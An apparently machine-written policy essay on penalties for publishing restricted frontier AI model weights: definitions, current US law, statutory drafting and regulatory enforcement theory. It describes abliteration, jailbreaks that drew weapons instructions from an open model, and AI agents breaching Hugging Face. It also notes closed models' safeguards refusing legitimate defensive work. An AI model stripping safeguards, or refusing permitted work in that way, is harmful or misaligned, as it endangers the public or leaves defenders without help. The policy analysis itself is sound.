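# Penalties for the unlawful public release of frontier AI model code

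## What unlawful release means and what the law says now

Penalties for the unlawful public release of frontier AI model code are sanctions a government could impose on a company or person that publishes a highly capable AI model without the government's permission. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used in training, by cost, or by the results of capability tests. No country appears to have a complete system of such penalties as of December 2026. The evidence about how such a system might work comes from proposals, bills, partial laws, older licensing schemes in other industries and a few real leaks.

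### Weights, software and publication

The term "model code" covers both parts of a model, its weights and its software. The weights are billions of numbers that training adjusts; CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as representing the model's knowledge. The software includes the program that loads the weights and uses them to answer questions, and any programs the developer used for training.

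The weights are the expensive part of a model. As Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, a system begins training as an empty structure of random numbers, so the software alone does very little. A statute that banned only the release of "source code" would fail to cover the part that matters most, though leaving out the software would also create a smaller gap. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca in March 2023 and then took it offline over worries about cost and safety, but the code and documentation for replicating it stayed on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

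American frontier companies have mostly kept their weights private. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes how a company usually runs the model on its own servers and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. Because the customer never holds the model, the company can monitor use, refuse a request, close an account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. According to CBS News, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned and reported accounts after finding use that could have supported biological weapons development.

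In an open-weight release, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Open source in the traditional sense also includes the materials needed to study and rebuild the system, as The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) points out, but publishing the weights is still enough to give a stranger a working model. Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Singh uses as an example in *Knowledge Nugget*, has 30 billion parameters and runs on a home computer with one consumer graphics chip. At two bytes per parameter, the file would take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Frontier models are usually much bigger, and Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that they seldom run on consumer machines. A person who downloaded one might have to rent computers to use it, but could keep a copy or pass it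 on without them.

Publication is practically irreversible. One reason is that copies persist. A developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot find every private drive that holds the file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says that developers lose control once the weights are out. Singh is a little more cautious and says that a developer may find it difficult to monitor or withdraw weights after wide distribution. Singh's wording is probably better for a legislator, because three downloads pose a different problem from thirty thousand.

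The second reason is that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for making weapons. Altering a model so that it stops refusing is called "abliteration". CBS News found that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, returned more than 8,000 listings. This shows that the technique is common, but not how many people use the models or how capable they are. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, but this is a sweeping claim and his company sells protection.

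Abliteration differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's restrictions with prompts, without altering the model. Both open and closed models can be jailbroken. Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and got it to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. The developer of a closed model could see such a jailbreak and patch the model for everyone at once. Moonshot could publish a corrected Kimi, but anyone who had kept the old version could still use it.

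### Three routes to the public

A restricted model is one whose weights or code nobody may publish without government permission. Its code could reach the public in three ways, each with a different person at fault.

A company may release model code deliberately, as Meta lawfully did with its Llama models. Smith cites these as an example of systems uploaded in full for anyone to download or modify. Under a licensing law, a deliberate release would be the simplest case to prove, because a large upload under the company's name follows from a decision that somebody probably wrote down.

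An insider, such as an employee, a contractor or an outside researcher with authorised access, may leak a model. The best-known case involved access for outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta announced the original LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights instead of publishing them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites, in violation of Meta's distribution terms. Meta set those terms itself, and no government permission was involved. The case shows how quickly limited sharing can turn into publication. It also raises the question of how much blame a developer deserves when it gives the file to many people and relies on their promises.

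An outsider may also steal the weights and post them. The theft and the posting are separate acts, and different people may commit them. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, in which case there is a theft but no public release. A criminal group might sell the file to someone who then posts it for free. The developer is the victim of the theft, but it may also be an offender if its security was so poor that the law punishes the failure. "Unlawful release" therefore means making a restricted model's code public without permission, whether on purpose or through a punishable failure to protect it.

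### What a licensing regime would add

Here, a licence means government permission to develop, hold or deploy a frontier model. It is different from a copyright licence, such as the Apache 2.0 terms on Muse Glimmer, in which an owner lets others use its work.

Most regulation punishes a breach after it happens. Anderljung and colleagues proposed licensing as a preventive alternative, in which a firm must get permission first, as in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. The main argument for licensing is that it applies before release, since nobody can recall a model's code afterward.

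They proposed two licences. A company would need a deployment licence before it made a new frontier model widely available, and would keep it by showing that it met a set of safety standards. They compared this to drug approval. A development licence would come earlier, before or during training, and might require the company to protect the model against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before starting a new training run. For this licence, which has fewer precedents, they cited the special certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft, and the Federal Select Agent Program, under which most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspection.

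The second licence matters for leaks because thieves can take a model before its developer has applied for a deployment licence. At that stage, only a development licence would oblige the company to secure the model. Smith also favoured licensing both development and deployment, and he added a third stage, hardware. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would hold one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. He would have attached conditions such as access controls and programmes to catch disloyal insiders.

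The deployment licence has a weakness that neither work deals with fully. Anderljung and colleagues counted both API access and open release as broad deployment. But a regulator can supervise a hosted model for as long as it runs and withdraw permission if something goes wrong, whereas permission to publish weights matters only on the day they are released. Smith wanted licence holders to monitor the inputs and outputs of their deployed models, which a developer cannot do for a model running on somebody else's machine. A workable regime would probably need a separate permission for publishing weights, with a harder test.

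These were hedged proposals. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and said that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. The paper also states that its many contributors did not all endorse every claim in it.

### The legal position in December 2026

The central American document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, not a statute. Section 3 directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers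 may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. It expressly mentions publication and release, so it covers open weights. The order also sets no penalty for a developer who does not take part in the framework. Its only section on prosecution concerns people who use AI to break into computers. A company that ignored the framework and published its weights would not have breached the order.

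People inside the government fought over whether the framework should be voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing, while others wanted the framework to be mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, confirms that the order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join. It leaves Congress to decide whether testing should be mandatory. H.R. 6356, a bill it mentions, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, which falls short of requiring developers to obtain permission. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set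 up a framework for transparency and security testing.

Critics say that a licensing system exists anyway. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank hostile to the administration, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Its argument rests on a series of events. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which led to their withdrawal from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview and said publicly that the government had asked it to. A report appeared on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress concludes that developers who have watched these events will treat a government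 request as mandatory.

The events are good evidence that the government influenced when and to whom companies released models. The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference, though a reasonable one. The charge that the administration contradicted its own order is weaker than it looks. Section 3(c) provides only that *this section* authorises no licensing; it does not forbid the government from getting a similar result under other powers, such as export control or government purchasing. Tillipman (2026) argues in an essay for the legal site Lawfare that federal procurement can impose the licensing mandate that the order disclaims. An analysis in Just Security makes the related point that the classified test is just the sort of measuring tool a mandatory regime would need.

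"De facto licensing" is of little use for deciding penalties, though. The episodes all concerned access to models that companies ran on their own servers, and none involved a company publishing weights. A fine or a prosecution also needs a rule that the accused could have read beforehand, so a framework that the government keeps secret is a poor basis for either.

For a time, American export law covered model weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed certain model weights on the export control list, under entry 4E091, though the government later said it would not enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded it and removed the entry, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, presented the change as a matter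 of remote access to chips and servers in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Export licensing would have addressed public release only partly at best, because it governs transfers abroad or to foreigners, not publication as such.

The United States appears to have no general federal requirement for a licence to publish weights. The position elsewhere is less certain, because Holland & Knight and the Congressional Research Service describe only American law. No full licensing regime has come to light in any jurisdiction, but a narrower permit rule may exist somewhere. The public debate is at an early stage. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance was pressing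 lawmakers to keep such models available, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

### The four sanctions

Anderljung and colleagues suggested three of the sanctions in the table: fines, the loss of a licence and, for especially serious cases, criminal sentences like those for securities fraud. The fourth is a shutdown order, which legally requires the recipient to stop training, serving, hosting or distributing a model. The table shows how a licensing law could arrange these sanctions, but no country has enacted the whole arrangement.

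| Sanction | Who would impose it | On whom | What it can achieve after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | A regulator or a court | The developer, and websites or cloud companies that host copies | Stops the official service and removes copies that the authorities can find; leaves private copies working |
| Fine | An agency or a court | Usually the company; possibly an individual | Takes away profit and deters the next release; recovers no copies |
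| Loss of licence (suspension or revocation) | The licensing authority | The licence holder only | Keeps the company from training or deploying further models; has no hold on a thief or leaker who never had a licence |
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor brings it; a court convicts and sentences | Individuals, and in some systems companies | Punishes the person responsible and deters others within reach of the courts; recovers no copies |

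## Deciding which releases to forbid

A legislature must define the offence before a regulator can apply any of these sanctions. Its drafters must decide which models the law covers, which acts it forbids, whether software and altered copies count, who is exempt and when a restriction ends. They can compare the wording of two American texts: a draft bill by the policy writer Dean W. Ball and the withdrawn export control on weights. Neither makes it an offence to publish a model, so drafters can borrow only parts of them.

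### Which models the law covers

A law can identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training, the money spent, or test results. Computing power is easy to count, but numerical limits go out of date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, gave an example in its 2024 study of open weights. The executive order then in force described the models of concern as having "tens of billions of parameters". Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, fell below that line but beat the older Llama 2 70B, which met the definition, on several benchmarks. Some tools for designing biological molecules also fall below the line, with only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA thought such numbers useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

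Some proposals use financial thresholds, which are easier to audit. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would impose safety-reporting duties on any developer that, with its affiliates, had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous 36 months. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would apply its full licensing scheme only above very large revenue and AI spending thresholds, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi, who had not yet read the bill closely. A spending threshold is a sensible way to choose which companies must hold a licence but a bad way to define unlawful release, because an employee who leaks the weights has no research budget, yet the weights are just as dangerous in his hands.

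Tested capability is the criterion most closely tied to the harm. NTIA recommended that the government keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, a threshold and a set of possible responses. But a developer cannot know that a model is restricted until somebody has tested it, and it would be unfair to punish a release under a standard the accused could not have checked. A law could address this by requiring developers to submit models above a set level of compute or spending for testing. The regulator would then enter any model that crossed the capability threshold on a public register, and the offence would be releasing a registered model. The law would also have to forbid publishing a submitted model before the result arrives, because a company could otherwise avoid the register by releasing the model before testing was finished.

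A register would also help answer the complaint that AI law goes out of date. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, told a conference in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He was exaggerating, but a regulator can update a register as new models appear, whereas Congress cannot amend a statute for each one.

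### Which acts count

Ball's draft contains a careful definition of "distribution mode", the manner in which someone provides a model. It has four forms:

- open-weights release, "making model parameters available for download";
- open-source release, which adds the code and training data, under a recognised open-source licence;
- hosted inference, through an API or a website;
- on-device distribution.

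The definition has very little effect in the draft itself. A court hearing a common-law claim over harm from AI "should consider" the distribution mode and whether anyone had material control over the system. The draft expressly creates no new claim or defence and no presumption of liability from open release. In the preamble, Ball also favours tort law over licensing, so a legislature that based an offence on his definition would be using it for a purpose he opposes.

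The phrase "available for download" would need some repairs because it doesn't specify who can download. It covers both a private link for one customer and a public page, but not a hard drive sent by post. On-device distribution is also hard to classify. A phone that runs a model locally stores the weights, perhaps encrypted, and a skilled owner might extract them. A release law should probably treat on-device distribution as publication unless the developer can show that the protection prevents extraction.

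The law should treat "transferring" a model as a separate act from "publishing" it. In the LLaMA leak, Meta transferred the model to researchers, and someone later published it. A law that forbade only publication would allow a company to give a restricted model to a hundred careless recipients. The law should also forbid transfers to anyone the licence does not cover, but not all transfers, because that would stop a developer from copying its own files to a rented data centre.

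Failure to secure the weights is the hardest act to define. Ball's draft lists "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of unreleased model weights" as a critical safety incident. It would require large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect their weights and respond to such incidents, and the Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties for violations. But the draft sets no minimum standard of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection and following that description, even if the model was then stolen. An offence of failing to secure weights needs a standard set outside the company, in the licence or in regulations. Otherwise a court would have to judge the company's security by the theft alone, and a determined intelligence service may defeat even good security.

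### Software, weights and altered copies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the export control on model weights. It singled out weights because supporting code is often already public, or is easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train. Ball's draft also separates weights from code, defining a "model" as the trained artefact and a "system" as one or more models together with code, tools and interfaces.

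A release offence should exempt most software. Publishing a general program for running models adds little danger, and a ban on publishing software would face a stronger free-speech challenge. However, the offence should cover unpublished software that would help someone reproduce or retrain a restricted model. The regulator could name such software in the model's register entry.

Altered copies need their own rule, since a leaker could change a few of a model's weights and claim to have published something else. Ball's definition of a model includes "fine-tuned derivatives", meaning versions that someone has trained further, and treats whoever did the fine-tuning as the developer. That suits his proposal because its main duties fall only on very large companies. A release law that used the same definition without a spending threshold would cover a great many hobbyists. Qwen, the model family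 of the Chinese company Alibaba, has 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, and no regulator could test them all. A narrower rule would restrict a derivative only if it contains weights taken from a restricted model, or if it crosses the capability threshold itself.

That rule does not cover distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model may behave like the old one without containing any of its weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot published its own weights. A legislature that wants to punish distillation should do so in a separate provision, because the evidence and the wrongdoer differ from those in a case of unlawful release.

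### Exemptions, and the lesson of 4E091

Entry 4E091 of the export control list came closest to a detailed exemption for public models. The bureau's rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. It also covered some weights produced abroad with equipment subject to American export rules, according to the text reproduced in the National Law Review.

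The entry did not cover weights that were already published, or closed models trained with fewer computing operations than the most advanced published model. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the second exclusion let the threshold rise as more advanced models were published. Suppose the most advanced published model had taken 3 units of computing power to train. A closed model that took 2 units would be exempt, and one that took 4 would need an export licence. If another company then published a more advanced model that had taken 5, the 4-unit model would be exempt as well.

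Exempting published weights was reasonable in an export law, because nothing is gained by stopping a company from sending abroad a file that anyone there can already download. But the exemption left the act of publication unpunished. A developer that sent controlled weights to one foreign customer without a licence would have broken the rule, but it could have put the same weights on a public website without breaking it, because they would then have counted as published.

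If a release law copied the exemption as it stands, the offence would be unenforceable, because every accused person could say that the model was public by the time the case began. The exemption has to be limited to models that somebody else had *lawfully* published before the accused acted. A foreign company's release should count as lawful here if it broke no law where it happened. How to treat people who repost a leaked file is a separate question about downstream users.

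Computing power is also a poor measure of whether open rivals have caught up. Publishing a mediocre model that was wastefully trained with enormous computing power could free much better closed models from control, while publishing an excellent model that was trained efficiently could leave the threshold where it was. The comparison should use the same tests that put the model on the register, and companies should not have to make it themselves. Under 4E091, a company could classify its own model, relying on official guidance or technical opinions, or ask the bureau to do it. ArentFox Schiff joked that self-classification might cause nightmares. That uncertainty is tolerable in an export form but much less so where a mistake could lead to a prosecution.

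Research needs an exemption too. NTIA wanted the government to be able to support structured access, in which approved researchers may use a model under set conditions. LLaMA leaked after Meta shared it with researchers, so an exemption for anyone who claims a research purpose would be careless. The law could exempt named researchers working on the developer's servers, and allow copies to leave those servers only if the work requires it and the recipient accepts the same security duties as the developer.

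### How a restriction ends

A restriction can end on a fixed date, after a review, or when some event occurs. Ball's draft takes the first approach, barring certain state AI laws for three years, after which the section "has no further force or effect". The wording is easy to reuse, but three years is far too long for a restriction on one model. If open models catch up in about four months, the restriction would stay in force for more than two and a half years afterwards.

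A better arrangement might be a six-month restriction that the regulator could renew only after retesting the model alongside the best open rivals. Developers could ask for an earlier review when a strong rival appears. The statute should also provide that the end of a restriction does not excuse a release made while it was in force. Without that clause, an offender could escape punishment by dragging out the case until the restriction ended.

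### Whether to forbid any release at all

One reason to forbid some releases is that publication is irreversible. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) and found it strong at building complete cyberattacks without human help, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison deserves some caution. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had already described open release of such models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four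 months ago*.

NTIA advised against restrictions in 2024. It found too little evidence to conclude either that they were appropriate then or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and intervene if the added risk substantially outweighed the benefit. The interventions it listed included licensing before release. It also warned that a ban would limit what researchers could learn from open models.

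This was a sensible judgement on the models of 2024, but it is weak support for leaving the models of late 2026 unrestricted. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have since measured the cyber abilities of open models, which is the evidence NTIA wanted. But the American part of its plan is incomplete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing office, did assess Zhipu's GLM-5.3, but The Straits Times reports that the White House told AI companies in August that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models. Without routine tests, a regulator would have no good basis for deciding which releases to forbid.

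The technology industry opposed prohibition in a joint letter of 24 July 2026, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The letter had 25 signatories at first (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*). CBS News later counted more than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and *Cui Bono*, a newsletter essay, reported more than 270 within two weeks. The signatories nevertheless conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), that a developer loses control after release.

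They argued that defenders need models as capable as those of the attackers. An incident that month supports them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and when its staff asked leading closed models for help in analysing the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. The closed models failed on a kind of request that is not rare, but defenders can use the most capable model without everyone having its weights. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview without publishing it, and according to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A release law should come with a fast way for defenders to get access, because a programme that takes weeks to approve an applicant is useless during a break-in.

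The signatories also argued that openness makes models safer, since more people can examine them and develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that openness was at least as likely to make them less safe. Both may be partly right, because outside researchers can find flaws in open weights, but nobody can force an attacker to install the fix.

The signatories argued on economic grounds that open weights lower prices, strengthen competition and avoid reliance on a few providers, whose closed models could become single points of failure. These benefits are large, but most of them do not depend on publishing the most dangerous models. Xinhua reports that the signatories recommended using efficient, specialised models for most work and keeping frontier-scale capability for the most demanding problems. A register with a high threshold would leave nearly all of that work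 untouched. The industry has good reason to fear a low or drifting threshold, which would affect more of it.

Both camps have money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many closed developers hold their safety views sincerely but are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open models. Signatories that sell the chips and servers on which open models run may be sincere too, but they also have a commercial interest. Amodei's stated position is narrower than his critics suggest. *Cui Bono* quotes him as saying that Anthropic "never advocated for a ban" and reports that he wants mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

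The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has proposed offering AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for open releases, instead of banning such releases. The institute's *New Policy Memo* credits the plan to its scholars Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer. American AI companies want the protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. A company that claimed it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The aim is to win back developers from Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The scholars admit that the range of models both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

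One advantage of the plan over a pure prohibition is that it gives companies a lawful way to publish and something in return for using it. But an offence is still needed. Failing an evaluation means little if the developer may publish the model anyway, and a company that never claimed the antitrust protection would have no obligations under the plan. The schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, who would be holding up a release the company had promised. The plan and a release offence would work quite well together, with the same evaluation used to decide what a company must publish and what it must not.

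### What a delay is worth

The letter's remaining objection, and its most serious, is that restrictions at home may only move innovation abroad. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in a few months, a domestic ban delays public access to that capability by only those months.

The length of the delay depends on the measure. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which favours open models, put the lag at 4.4 months in September. The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). When Moonshot published the weights of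 Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi still led the open models on 3 December, when that score was 93 days old.

The lag is longer for cyberattacks, which matter more here than general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

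The time gained by banning one release is the lag minus the time between the closed model's launch and the day its weights would otherwise have become public. If the result is negative, the ban gains nothing. The table shows the gain for each estimate, assuming that the ban works perfectly.

| Source of the lag | Gain if the weights would have come out at launch | Three months after launch | Six months after launch |
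|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, Fable 5.1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months | none | none |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 1 month | none |
| Mozilla, length of task, in Tom's Hardware | 4.4 months | 1.4 months | none |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber, in The Decoder | 4 to 7 months | 1 to 4 months | 0 to 1 month |
| Barry, cyber | 6 to 7 months | 3 to 4 months | 0 to 1 month |

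A theft before launch does more damage. If an insider posted a model two months before its developer planned to launch it, the loss would grow from Epoch AI's four-month lag to six months. Punishment can protect the most in these cases, which result from leaks and poor security, not from a company's decision to publish.

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, on 1 December. Ergo scored 323 on the index that Raschka used, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had already been public for 27 days, scored 337. On that measure, banning Ergo's release would have gained nothing. Since the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, an offence of deliberate publication would forbid few releases that anyone now plans to make, though it would matter if a company at the frontier decided to publish its weights.

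A delay of several months can still be useful. Fasano and colleagues present the roughly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and their report on GLM-5.3 as a head start for defenders, who found those 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. The delay came from Anthropic's decision to limit access and the ordinary lag of open models, not from any law, and finding a vulnerability is not the same as repairing it. Still, the example shows that defenders can use the extra time.

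The gain also repeats with each new model. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured cyber ability by the length of task a model completes half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by the same amount of time. Keeping each frontier model closed therefore leaves anyone who relies on open weights about one doubling behind. In April 2026 that meant tasks of roughly an hour and a half instead of three hours.

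These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Hardware requirements also lengthen the practical gap. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it, so most people who download the file cannot run it on their own machines.

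Mozilla's growth rates, however, imply that open models would catch up with closed ones in roughly 11 months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is about 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month. This extrapolation is probably too simple. Following a leader is easier than passing one, particularly for developers who learn from the leader's outputs. Epoch AI had also earlier put the average lag at three months, so by its measure the gap has not been closing.

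Restricting a model stops making sense once a lawfully published model performs as well on the dangerous tasks that put the restricted one on the register. General ability is the wrong test. With a lag of four months in general ability and six to seven months in cyber ability, a regulator that watched only the general index would lift a cyber restriction two or three months too early.

Courts should base punishment on what the release gave away on the day it happened. Few serious cases would reach judgment within four months, so if courts asked whether the release still mattered on the day of the trial, nearly every defendant would go free. Posting a model six months ahead of its open rivals does far more harm than posting it a week ahead. Someone who posts a model after a rival has lawfully published an equal one should have a complete defence to the charge of unlawful release, even if the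 regulator has not yet updated the register.

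## Matching the sanction to the breach

Regulators in many industries begin with mild measures and keep severe ones in reserve. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite turned this practice into a theory. The approach suits most breaches an AI company might commit, such as filing a late report or neglecting an access control, but it is a poor fit for the publication of weights, which cannot be reversed.

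### Why regulators start low

The theory arranges sanctions in a pyramid. In the book's example, an inspector first tries persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, closure of the plant or suspension of the licence, and finally permanent revocation of the licence. The base is wide because most cases should end there. *Responsive regulation*, a summary on Braithwaite's website, describes a presumption in favour of the lower steps until they fail.

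The rule for moving between steps comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated game. In any one round, each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both cheat than if they both cooperate. Over many rounds, the regulator often does best with "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it at once, and cooperating again when the firm does.

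Braithwaite reached the same rule through fieldwork. He interviewed executives and watched inspections in several industries, including nursing homes and coal mines, and met managers who obeyed expensive rules even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Treating such managers as crooks makes them less willing to comply, but others obey only when disobedience costs money. An inspector who starts gently and then gets tough can deal with both kinds without knowing in advance which one they face. Punishment is also expensive, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. They thought persuasion especially useful where technology changes faster than detailed rules can, as it does in AI.

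The mild steps work only if firms believe the severe ones are a real threat. The book cites Chester Bowles, who thought, from his experience at the American price control office during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey if the threat to the 5% was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression. The evidence for the pyramid was also thin in 1992. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or closing down broadcasters, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether those agencies got better results than the others.

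A regulator also needs penalties of increasing severity to make its threats credible. A broadcasting regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot use it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows that. An AI regulator that could only revoke licences would have the same problem, because nobody would believe a threat to close a major company over a late incident report.

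### Where the logic fails

Tit-for-tat enforcement works only if the regulator and the firm will deal with each other again. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that persuasion fails in a one-off encounter with a firm that cares only about profit. They also accepted that some offences are too lucrative to deter and some offenders too irrational. For these cases they wanted incapacitation, which removes the ability to offend, for example by revoking a licence. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) reports a more direct objection from the pyramid's critics, that where the risk is potentially catastrophic, the right response may be to go straight to the higher levels.

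Publishing a restricted model is a one-off encounter of this kind. The regulator may deal with the company for decades, but it will never get another chance to keep that model private, so a warning letter sent after the release would come too late to prevent it.

The book's main argument against punishing at once is that the state can afford automatic punishment only for the most serious offences. That argument has little force here, because few companies train frontier models and a regulator would probably see very few unlawful releases. Baldwin and Black also point out that competition often influences companies more than regulation does. A developer losing customers to rivals with open models might publish its own, even if the regulator had treated the developer patiently.

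The pyramid still suits the period before a release. A licensed company would have continuing duties to control access to the weights, submit models for testing and report incidents, and it can fix most breaches of them. The regulator can therefore warn first and punish later. It should allow little time between steps, though, because a missing access control can lead to a leak within days.

The regulator also has to know about the breaches. Baldwin and Black describe how British fisheries officials relied heavily on crews to report their own catches, which the crews extensively under-reported. Government auditors thought it impossible to say how many infringements went undetected. An AI regulator would need its own inspectors, because if it relied on companies' descriptions of their own security, it would have the same problem and might first learn of a weakness when the weights appeared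 online.

A deliberate release should therefore start near the top of the pyramid, with at least a large fine and a suspended licence, but not at the very top. If publication alone brought the maximum penalty, the company would have nothing more to lose by hiding what it had done or refusing to say who had downloaded the file. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a similar effect when a standard becomes so strict that it threatens firms' survival. Many firms then decide that, since they face severe punishment anyway, they may as well commit a more serious breach. Permanent revocation is best kept for companies that behave badly in the days after a release, or that have done the same thing before, so that a first-time offender still has a reason to behave well.

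### What should move a case up or down

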